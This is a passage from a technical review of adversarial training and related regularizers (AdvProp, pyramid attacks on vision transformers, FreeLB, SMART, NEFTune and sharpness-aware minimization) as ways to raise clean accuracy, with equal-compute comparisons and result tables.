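Mei and colleagues tested AdvProp at the ordinary budget by cutting its training short. Their ordinary ResNet-50 trained for 105 epochs, so AdvProp got 15:

| Method | Epochs | Training cost | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
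| Ordinary training | 105 | 1× | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 105 | 7× | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 15 | 1× | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 105 | 3× | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 35 | 1× | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1× | 76.5% |

With equal training compute, standard AdvProp was 9.4 points worse than ordinary training. It was still 2.3 points worse with the attack that needed the least compute. This makes it a poor choice for anyone with a fixed and fairly small compute budget.

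The one-step version at full length was better than the five-step version on clean pictures and cost less than half as much, so much of the original expense was unnecessary for clean accuracy. (The five-step version was still more robust to corruption.) Fast AdvProp starts from this and makes three more savings:

1. It attacks only a fifth of the pictures and leaves the rest clean. With a one-step attack, this reduces the cost of an epoch from 3 to 1.2 times the ordinary cost.
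2. It uses each attack pass twice. The backward pass, which computes the gradient that shows how to alter the picture, can also show how to change the weights, so the network learns from the starting point of the attack (the picture plus random noise) at no extra cost.
3. It shortens training from 105 epochs to 87, which brings the total cost back to that of ordinary training.

Naive training on adversarial images failed. Batch normalization leaked information between images that were attacked and trained on together, and training accuracy was higher on attacked images (88.0%) than on clean ones (73.3%). Mei and colleagues fixed the leak by shuffling attacked images between processors. They also halved the weight of each image used in an attack, since it entered the loss twice, and rescaled the gradients so that the main, auxiliary and shared layers learned at similar speeds. Without the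 reweighting and rescaling, accuracy was 76.20%, the same as with ordinary training.

The complete Fast AdvProp method beat ordinary training by 0.3 points (150 of the 50,000 validation photographs) on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and tied with it on ResNet-101. Robustness to corruption improved on all three networks. In object detection, where a model must also locate the objects in a picture, the score on clean pictures stayed at 35.8 and the score on corrupted ones rose from 17.6 to 19.0. With no more compute than ordinary training, the method mainly improves robustness and gives at most a small gain in clean accuracy.

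Besides limiting AdvProp to the ordinary amount of training computation, a fair test would give ordinary training seven times that amount, but Mei and colleagues report no such run. If a conventional network has stopped improving after 105 epochs, more computation would not help it, and AdvProp is a real way to turn computation into accuracy. Two results hint that this is so. Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy peaked after about 150,000 updates and could then decline slightly. A larger conventional network also failed to catch up, as B8 with ordinary training scored 84.8% and B7 with AdvProp scored 85.2%. AdvProp also adds computation only during training. B6 with AdvProp was 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary B7 and needs about half the computation to classify a picture, which may matter more to a company that classifies billions of them.

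Ordinary training can benefit from a longer schedule if the augmentation is strong enough. For Mixup and CutMix, two methods that blend training images together, Mei and colleagues had to extend training to 180 and 210 epochs to get the full benefit. A fair comparison for AdvProp would therefore be a long run of ordinary training with well-tuned augmentation.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. It normally uses layer normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image, so clean and adversarial images cannot distort each other's statistics. If batch normalization was the main obstacle, transformers should benefit from adversarial examples without auxiliary layers.

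*RobustART* (2021) compared many architectures and found that training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. The same training also raised the accuracy of MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. Training a ViT on adversarial images alone failed to converge.

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, got a larger gain by changing the shape of the attack. A pixel attack can destroy the object in a picture if ε is large. Making the whole picture brighter changes the pixel values far more but leaves the object recognisable. Their pyramid attack combines both kinds of change, adding up perturbations at several scales:

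$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s} m_s\,\delta_s\Big), \qquad \|\delta_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

At scale *s*, the perturbation shifts every pixel in an *s* × *s* square by the same amount, up to a maximum of *m* × ε. The default scales are 32, 16 and 1 pixels, with multipliers *m* of 20, 10 and 1 and ε = 6/255. On the 0–255 scale, a single pixel can shift by up to 6 and a 32 × 32 block by up to 120. A person would easily notice a shift of 120 across a block, so the method is closer to augmentation guided by an adversary than to a defence against hidden attacks.

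Herrmann and colleagues also ran controls with random changes. All the networks below are ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

| Altered copies added in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.92% |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% |
| Pixel attack | 80.42% |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71% |

Random changes had almost no effect, so nearly all of the gain came from the adversary. Adversarial training also raised accuracy, from 84.42% to 85.35%, when the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset, and then fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images. This is some evidence that adversarial training can help even when data are plentiful.

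The gain depended on disabling the same random units and layers for a clean picture and its attacked copy, as Herrmann and colleagues did. The usual practice was to switch dropout off for attacked pictures, so attacked pictures updated the whole network while clean ones updated only part of it. Without matching, training with the pyramid attack gave 79.43% accuracy and the pixel attack 79.35%, both below ordinary training. The lack of matching may also explain why a later comparison found that AdvProp lowered a ViT's accuracy from 79.91% to 79.54%.

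Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe discrete adversarial training for image classifiers in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training often helps language models on ordinary tasks, and they suspected that this was because text is made of discrete symbols. Changes to text can resemble mistakes people really make, such as typos, whereas faint pixel noise rarely occurs in nature. They therefore used VQGAN, an image generator that represents a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook of visual words. Their method rebuilds a picture from its codebook entries, computes the direction that raises the classifier's loss, moves the original picture in that direction and rebuilds it again. This changes some of the visual words, and the classifier trains on the resulting picture.

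Training on adversarial images produced with VQGAN raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 79.91% to 81.46% and that of ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 76.52%, without auxiliary layers. How much the attack contributed is less clear than in the pyramid experiments, because clean accuracy was still high when Mao and colleagues set the attack strength to zero, so that images only passed through VQGAN. Robustness was lowest at that setting. The gain also depended on the image generator. With a lower-quality one taken from OpenAI's DALL-E, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 75.23%, below that of ordinary training.

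*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that clean and adversarial images did not need separate batch statistics, and that a few parameters specific to each kind of image were enough. In a ViT, these could be just the classification token, an extra learned input that the network uses to produce its final answer. ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy rose 1.12 points to 83.76%. Treating the two kinds of image separately therefore does seem to help, but the original explanation, based on batch statistics, was too narrow.

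### Smaller gains over stronger baselines

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, reduced the computation needed for the pyramid attack by learning one pattern for the whole data set. Each training step improves the pattern slightly using gradients that the backward pass already produces, so the method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. They tested it on ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, with weak augmentation, which only cropped and flipped pictures, and strong augmentation, which added Mixup and random transformations.

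| Method | Training time | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.7 hours | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Pyramid attack, one step | 36.5 hours | 73.52% | 79.46% |
| Pyramid attack, three steps | 61.8 hours | 74.68% | 80.19% |
| Pyramid attack, five steps | 88.9 hours | 74.18% | 80.10% |
| Universal pyramid pattern | 26.6 hours | 74.57% | 80.28% |

The five-step attack added 1.28 points with weak augmentation. With strong augmentation, it added only about a quarter of a point and made training take seven times as long. The strong augmentation had added almost 7 points without lengthening training.

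This is a much smaller gain than the 1.8 points that Herrmann and colleagues reported. A stronger baseline is a more likely explanation than network size, because their pyramid attack also added 1.3 points to a transformer smaller than ViT-S/16. Chiang and colleagues used an improved training recipe, and their small transformer matched the ordinary ViT-B/16 in the earlier experiments. If the baseline explains the difference, part of the earlier gain made up for weaknesses in the earlier recipe that changes needing less compute could also have fixed. The stronger baseline also casts some doubt on Herrmann and colleagues' remark that longer training did not improve their ordinary ViT-B/16, since a better recipe might have made the extra time useful.

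The universal pattern fooled the network far less often than the attacks tailored to each picture, yet it raised clean accuracy at least as much. Among these methods, then, an attack's strength is a poor guide to how much training on it raises clean accuracy. The pyramid structure was essential, because a universal pattern without it slightly lowered accuracy at every perturbation size tested.

Mao and colleagues also found that adversarial training added little accuracy to a strong baseline. Their best network was ViT-Huge, pretrained by masked autoencoding, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture. It scored 86.90% without adversarial training and 87.02% after fine-tuning on their discrete attacks, a difference of 60 photographs. Corruption error still improved clearly, from 33.92 to 31.40.

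### After the ImageNet records

AdvProp's 85.5% accuracy was a record for networks trained without extra data. The masked autoencoder later beat it by 1.4 points, also without extra data and without using adversarial images. ImageNet is also no longer the main measure of progress. The leading systems are now general-purpose models, and their developers mostly report results on tests of reasoning, programming, and tasks that combine text and images.

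Recent research on adversarial training often addresses the original problem, the loss of clean accuracy. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this loss a key limitation of the method. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of it to features that are hard for networks to learn from adversarial images, and redesigns the training labels to make the task easier. This improved both clean and robust accuracy, although the comparison was with related adversarial methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also aims to reconcile the two kinds of accuracy. Such work tries to make networks robust with less loss of accuracy, which differs from AdvProp's goal of raising clean accuracy. Adversarial training is still used for that purpose, as in the 2025 experiments on bird sounds, but those used a far smaller and more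 specialised data set than ImageNet.

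## Adversarial perturbations in language model fine-tuning

Adversarial training at first lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but it improved language models' results on ordinary tasks almost from the start. The method has to be different for text because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another, which may change the sentence's meaning. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used existing attack programs to generate misleading sentences, discarded the weaker ones and showed the rest to human annotators. The annotators did not agree on 30–40% of these, and another 20–30% had changed so much that the original label was wrong.

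### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient-based attacks from image recognition work on them. If *X* is the list of embeddings for a passage, the attack adds a small perturbation δ and the model processes *X* + δ.

An attacker can choose which words to type into someone else's model but cannot directly perturb its embeddings, and the perturbed embeddings usually match no text that anybody could write. Training on them therefore works as a regularizer rather than an imitation of a realistic attack. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) state in *ARCH* that the goal of such training in language processing is better performance on clean data.

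Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow started this line of work in 2016 with *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They applied adversarial training and virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels, to the embeddings of text classifiers. They also normalized the embeddings, because a network could otherwise reduce the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by making its embeddings larger.

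### FreeLB

In 2018, Google released BERT, which learns from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words. Developers often fine-tune it on only a few thousand labelled examples, and even the smaller standard version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters, so overfitting is a serious risk.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, attacked the embeddings with PGD during fine-tuning. Like Fast AdvProp, FreeLB ("free large-batch") saves computation by using each backward pass of the attack to train the weights as well. With *K* attack steps, each round of training goes as follows:

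1. Take a batch of labelled passages and add a small random perturbation to their embeddings.
2. Run the model and compute two gradients of the loss, one for the weights and one for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/*K* of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it has grown larger than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been *K* steps, then update the weights once, using the total.

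The weights therefore move along the average gradient

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

This is like training on a batch *K* times as large, in which each passage appears with a series of increasingly harmful perturbations. The method is "free" only compared with PGD, since three attack steps still take about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

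The main test was GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with a better pretraining recipe, from 88.5 to 88.8. Both RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Among the individual tasks, BERT-base improved by 3.7 points on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, but got slightly worse at recognising paraphrases.

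Part of FreeLB's benefit depends on how it handles dropout. If dropout switches off different units at each attack step, every step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same units off for all the steps in a round, much as Herrmann and colleagues later did with vision transformers. On GLUE's grammar task, RoBERTa-large scored 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.3 with FreeLB when the dropped units changed between steps, and 71.1 with FreeLB when they stayed the same.

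### SMART and the GLUE results

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, made two changes to fine-tuning. They added a smoothness penalty, which is virtual adversarial training applied to embeddings:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *D* is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They also penalized updates that moved the model's predictions far from those of a running average of its recent weights. This was meant to stop fine-tuning from erasing what the model had learned in pretraining.

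SMART, which combines an adversarial penalty with damped updates, raised BERT-base's accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%. The penalty alone also reached 71.2%, and damping alone reached 70.8%, a difference of one example in RTE's 277-example development set. Either change was therefore enough on this small task. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 training examples, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with both changes but only to 84.8% with damping alone.

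*Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, by Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), describes a variant that pushes each example towards the wrong labels the model most often chooses. It raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE's development sets from 81.5 to 84.2. BERT-large, which is three times the size, scored 84.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. Training took about twice as long but, as with AdvProp, the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

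However, GLUE scores may overstate how well these methods work. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested BERT-base on five other tasks, including reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and finding names in text. The average score fell by 0.1 points with SMART, by about 0.3 with FreeLB and by 0.8 with plain adversarial training. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, FreeLB lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.8%. Wu and colleagues argue that the usual attacks on such tasks mostly fool the small classifier on top of the language model and barely disturb the model itself. When they changed the attack to disturb both, the average score rose by 2.0 points.

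Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) tests whether these methods help against attacks on actual text, such as typos, synonyms and distracting sentences. SMART raised RoBERTa-large's AdvGLUE score from 50.2 to 53.7 and its ordinary GLUE score from 91.4 to 92.6, though the model still failed on nearly half of the attacked text. With BERT-large, SMART lowered the AdvGLUE score from 33.7 to 30.3 and barely changed the GLUE score. FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's GLUE score by 0.8 points but its AdvGLUE score by only 0.3, so FreeLB's gain on ordinary tasks does not seem to depend on better resistance to realistic attacks.

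### Adversarial pretraining and DeBERTa

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied the perturbations during pretraining in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. Their method, ALUM, uses a smoothness penalty like SMART's but without the damping. This penalty suits pretraining better than label-based attacks do, because a hidden word often has several acceptable replacements, which makes the "correct" label partly arbitrary.

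They pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps and used ALUM in the second half. They also ran an equal-budget comparison, in which an ordinary model trained for 1.6 million steps and took about as long as the adversarial one. All three models then had the same ordinary fine-tuning:

| Pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
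| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

SQuAD is a reading comprehension test, scored here by how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Longer training accounts for roughly a third to a half of ALUM's gain, but not the rest. This is the best evidence in this area that an adversarial method can be worth its computation. The regularization account predicts a gain in this setting, since the training text was only 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia, which a million steps repeat many times.

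Liu and colleagues report that RoBERTa, which had already trained on far more text, also improved when they continued its pretraining with ALUM, while continued ordinary pretraining did not help. Wu and colleagues had less success with FreeLB. After the same number of extra pretraining steps, BERT-base scored 42.7 on a commonsense test with FreeLB and 42.6 without it, and each FreeLB step takes more computation.

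DeBERTa, a Microsoft model from 2020, also used adversarial perturbations in fine-tuning, through a method called SiFT. Embeddings differ in length between words, and the differences grow in larger models, which makes a perturbation of fixed size unreliable. SiFT therefore normalizes the embeddings before perturbing them, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had done. The developers used it only for their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. They left a full study of SiFT for later, so it is unclear how much the method contributed to that model's results.

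### Random noise as a substitute

If embedding perturbations work only as a regularizer, random ones might work as well as adversarial ones. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* with R3F, which keeps the smoothness penalty but draws the perturbation at random. R3F needs one extra forward pass and no extra backward pass. They report that it outperformed SMART and FreeLB, and they attribute this to preserving the general-purpose features from pretraining, which ordinary fine-tuning degrades.

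Zuo and colleagues compared the methods on GLUE, using BERT-base, and on translation between English and three other languages. The translation column below averages six BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations:

| Method | Perturbation | GLUE | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 81.5 | 33.25 |
| FreeLB | Adversarial | 83.3 | 33.87 |
| R3F | Random | 83.7 | 34.03 |
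| SMART | Adversarial | 83.8 | 34.17 |

R3F outperformed FreeLB on both GLUE and translation, and achieved 96% of SMART's gain on GLUE and 85% on translation. SMART beat R3F in five of the six translation directions, so the adversary probably helps a little. Zuo and colleagues found that they could reuse perturbations for several passes through the data. The reused perturbations are weak attacks because the model has changed since they were computed, but they raised the GLUE average to 84.5 and cut training time by up to 70%.

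In a more tightly controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues changed the perturbation but kept the training objective fixed. On MNLI, BERT-base scored 84.3% with no perturbation, 84.1% with random noise and 85.2% with an adversarial perturbation. The adversarial perturbation beat random noise by 0.4 points on a dialogue task, and the two tied on a commonsense task. The objective had no smoothness penalty, which may explain why random noise did so much worse on MNLI than it does in R3F. If so, much of R3F's benefit comes from the penalty.

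### NEFTune and longer answers

Random noise had its most dramatic success in instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to the embeddings and changed nothing else. For a passage of *L* tokens with *d* numbers per embedding, the noise is

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L\,d}}\,u$$

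where every entry of *u* is a random number between −1 and 1. They took this scaling rule from the literature on adversarial training, FreeLB included. The noise is tiny. With α = 5, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, no number changes by more than 0.0035.

The NEFTune paper measured its results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, won 29.8% of these comparisons after ordinary tuning on a dataset called Alpaca and 64.7% after tuning with NEFTune. On three other datasets, the gains were between 7.5 and 9.3 points. NEFTune also outperformed the adversarial method FreeLB. With ChatGPT as the judge, a LLaMA-1 model scored 62.3% after ordinary tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune.

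The model did not become noticeably more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, since scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks stayed about the same. Its answers did become much longer, from 375 characters on average to 1,062 in the Alpaca experiment, and both human and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by making an ordinary model write more. These results are for LLaMA-1 7B, tuned on Alpaca:

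| Method | Average length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 375 | 32.4% |
| Ordinary tuning, with a request for long, comprehensive answers | 621 | 48.0% |
| Ordinary tuning, with a minimum length of 250 tokens | 1,111 | 38.6% |
| NEFTune | 1,058 | 62.0% |

"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" concludes that length alone cannot explain the gain, but neither of its controls for length is very good. Asking the model for longer answers produced more than half of NEFTune's gain, even though those answers were still about 40% shorter than NEFTune's. Setting a minimum length matched the length of NEFTune's answers, but it forces the model to continue after it has finished, which is unlikely to produce good text. Another kind of noise made answers even longer without raising the win rate, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

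In a small human evaluation, the judges, who were the paper's own authors, preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 of the 118 comparisons that were not draws, or 75%. GPT-4 preferred it more often, in 93% of comparisons between the same two models. Concern about answer length also led AlpacaEval's developers to introduce a length-corrected score in 2024.

Jain and colleagues suggest that NEFTune stops the model from copying incidental features of its tuning data, such as wording and length. Alpaca's responses average only 270 characters, so a model that imitates them closely learns to be brief. Models tuned with NEFTune fitted the Alpaca data less closely but predicted the responses in a different dataset slightly better, as expected from a regularizer. Much of the 35-point gain may therefore come from not learning Alpaca's brevity, which better data could also prevent.

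### Gains by amount of data and strength of model

A regularizer should help less as labelled data become more plentiful. Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding SMART to MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once, and fine-tuning it on growing portions of SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs:

| Training examples | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 549 | 82.1% | 82.7% | 0.6 |
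| 5,493 | 85.2% | 86.0% | 0.8 |
| 54,936 | 88.4% | 88.7% | 0.3 |
| 549,367 | 91.5% | 91.6% | 0.1 |

The gain almost disappeared with the full dataset. On SciTail, a smaller set of science questions, the gain stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 points for training sets of 23 to 23,596 examples and showed no clear trend.

FreeLB's gains also shrink as the starting model gets stronger. Averaged over eight GLUE tasks, Zuo and colleagues found a gain of 1.9 points for BERT-base (from 81.4 to 83.3), while Zhu and colleagues found gains of 0.9 points for RoBERTa-large (88.9 to 89.8) and 0.6 for ALBERT-xxlarge (90.0 to 90.6). Stronger models have less room to improve, but that explains only part of the decline, because FreeLB also closed a smaller share of the distance to a perfect score, about 10% for BERT-base, 8% for RoBERTa-large and 6% for ALBERT-xxlarge.

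All three are small by current standards, and even the largest model in the NEFTune experiments, LLaMA-2 70B, dates from 2023. NEFTune's gain did not shrink with model size. On the Evol-Instruct dataset, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.4 for the 13-billion and 13.8 for the 70-billion. But the largest model's answers also grew by nearly half, from 852 characters to 1,241.

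## Training against perturbed weights: sharpness-aware minimization

Adversarial training makes a model robust to changes in its inputs. The same min-max idea also works for the weights, by training the model so that its loss stays low even after a small change to them in the worst direction. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a practical method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), for making networks more accurate on new data. On image classifiers, SAM has done better than AdvProp in equal-budget comparisons. Its results on language models are mixed, and researchers still disagree about why it works.

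### Sharp and flat minima

Flat minima of the training loss might generalize better, meaning that they give better results on new data. In the usual intuition, the loss is the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Training ends somewhere low, which may be a narrow ravine or a broad basin (a flat minimum). New data give a slightly different landscape, and a small shift can leave the same weights high on the wall of a ravine but hardly matters in a basin.

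Foret and colleagues backed the intuition with a bound. Let $L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training set and $L_D(\theta)$ the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. For any radius ρ, with high probability and under a technical condition,

$$L_D(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta+\nu) \;+\; h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

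Here ν is a change to the weights and *h* is an increasing function. The maximum is the worst training loss within a distance ρ, and the amount by which it exceeds the ordinary training loss is the sharpness:

$$\text{sharpness} = \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta+\nu) - L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)$$

The exact form of *h* depends on details of the proof, so SAM replaces it with ordinary weight decay:

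$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta+\nu) + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The bound motivates the method but guarantees very little for large networks. For a network with 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs with a loss between 0 and 1 and ρ = 0.05, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless the whole weight vector is shorter than about 0.024. Real weight vectors are far longer. The proof also works with random changes to the weights and introduces the worst case only at the end, because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* that the bound therefore covers average perturbations and not the direction SAM actually uses. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary training on random batches.)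 When Foret and colleagues tried random perturbations of the same length on CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower than with SAM, and the bound does not explain the difference.

### Two gradients per update

SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single step. For a small change ν, the loss is roughly $L(\theta) + \nu\cdot g$, where *g* is the gradient. Among all changes of length ρ, the one that raises this expression most points along the gradient:

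$$\hat\nu = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ρ = 0.05 the change to the weights is (0.03, 0.04). The fast gradient sign method follows from the same reasoning under the ℓ∞ norm. Foret and colleagues tried that norm for the weights, but the resulting models were less accurate.

Each update then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch and compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights.
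2. Rescale this gradient to length ρ and add it to the weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and move them against the gradient from step 3.

With a step size η, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+\hat\nu)$$

Each SAM update computes two gradients instead of one, so SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. SAM also treats $\hat\nu$ as constant when differentiating, even though it depends on θ, so some terms of the true derivative are left out. In a small test, including those terms made the network slightly less accurate, and Foret and colleagues could not explain why.

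The shift is tiny. A vector of length 0.05 spread evenly over 25 million weights changes each one by about 0.00001. Its effect depends on curvature, because near a minimum the slope is almost zero. Moving a distance ρ in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\rho^2$$

SAM finds flatter minima, as measured by the largest curvature of the loss. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues found that this curvature was about 24 after ordinary training and 1 after SAM. A weight perturbation of size ρ = 0.05 can therefore raise the loss by about 0.03 for the ordinary network and 0.00125 for the SAM network.

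### Adversarial weight perturbation

Leaving weight decay aside, SAM and adversarial training have almost the same objective. Adversarial training perturbs each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

SAM perturbs the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta+\nu,\,x,\,y)\big]$$

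Adversarial training and SAM both take gradient steps to increase the loss, then train at the highest-loss point they have found. The main structural difference is that adversarial training maximizes the loss separately for each image and then averages the results, whereas SAM's formula maximizes the average loss using one perturbation shared by all images.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does both at once. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) to deal with a form of overfitting. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training pictures much better than attacks on new ones. AWP's objective is

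$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In each training step, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) first uses PGD to alter the images. It then takes a gradient step that shifts the weights to raise the loss on those images and, as in SAM, updates the original weights using the gradient at the shifted weights. AWP limits the shift in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, so layers with larger weights can move further. It adds one pass through the network to the eleven that training with ten-step PGD already needs, so the extra computation is small.

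AWP narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. It is robustness research because it is designed to resist attacks on inputs. SAM perturbs the weights in nearly the same way but does not perturb the images, and it is designed to improve ordinary accuracy.

### Image classification at equal cost

Foret and colleagues designed their CIFAR experiments to allow for SAM's cost. They let ordinary training run for either the standard number of epochs or twice as many, and reported whichever result was better. They also repeated every run five times. SAM won or tied in every setting, but how much it won by depended on what other regularization the network already had. These are error rates on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for a large network called PyramidNet:

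| Other regularization | Ordinary training | SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping and cropping | 19.7% | 14.6% | 5.1 |
| AutoAugment | 14.6% | 11.6% | 3.0 |
| Flipping and cropping, with ShakeDrop | 14.5% | 13.3% | 1.2 |
| AutoAugment, with ShakeDrop | 10.6% | 10.3% | 0.3 |

ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network's layers during training. Each added regularizer reduced SAM's advantage, much as strong augmentation did with the pyramid attack on vision transformers. But on a wide ResNet trained for 200 epochs, SAM helped about as much with AutoAugment (2.2 points) as with simple augmentation (2.3 points).

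On ImageNet, the headline result is a fall in ResNet-152's error from 20.3% to 18.4%. SAM had 400 epochs in that comparison and ordinary training only 200, so SAM used about four times as much computation. The published results also allow comparisons at equal cost, in which SAM gets half as many epochs:

| Network | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
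|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

SAM lost narrowly on ResNet-50 at the smaller budget and won the other five comparisons. The two larger networks trained ordinarily had begun to overfit at 400 epochs, so a fairer comparison is between SAM's 200-epoch results and the best ordinary result at any length. SAM still wins by 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points, so it meets the equal-budget condition for these networks. AdvProp with its default attack did far worse than ordinary training with the same budget.

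However, these networks were trained with only light augmentation. When Foret and colleagues fine-tuned an EfficientNet-B7 trained with much stronger augmentation, its error fell only from 15.3% to 15.14%, about 80 fewer mistakes on the 50,000 validation photographs. The 15.3% matches the network's error before fine-tuning, so even this gain may partly come from the ten extra epochs.

SAM may not need to run for all of training. *Temperon* (Mastromichalakis, 2026) compared using SAM throughout a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-100 with using it in only the last 57 epochs. Average accuracy over five runs was 82.32% with SAM throughout and 82.34% with the late start, which needs about a fifth less computation.

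### Training on wrong labels

SAM's largest gains came with wrong training labels. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a share of CIFAR-10's training labels, kept the test labels correct, and trained a small ResNet. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Labels changed | Ordinary training | Mixup | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
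| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% |

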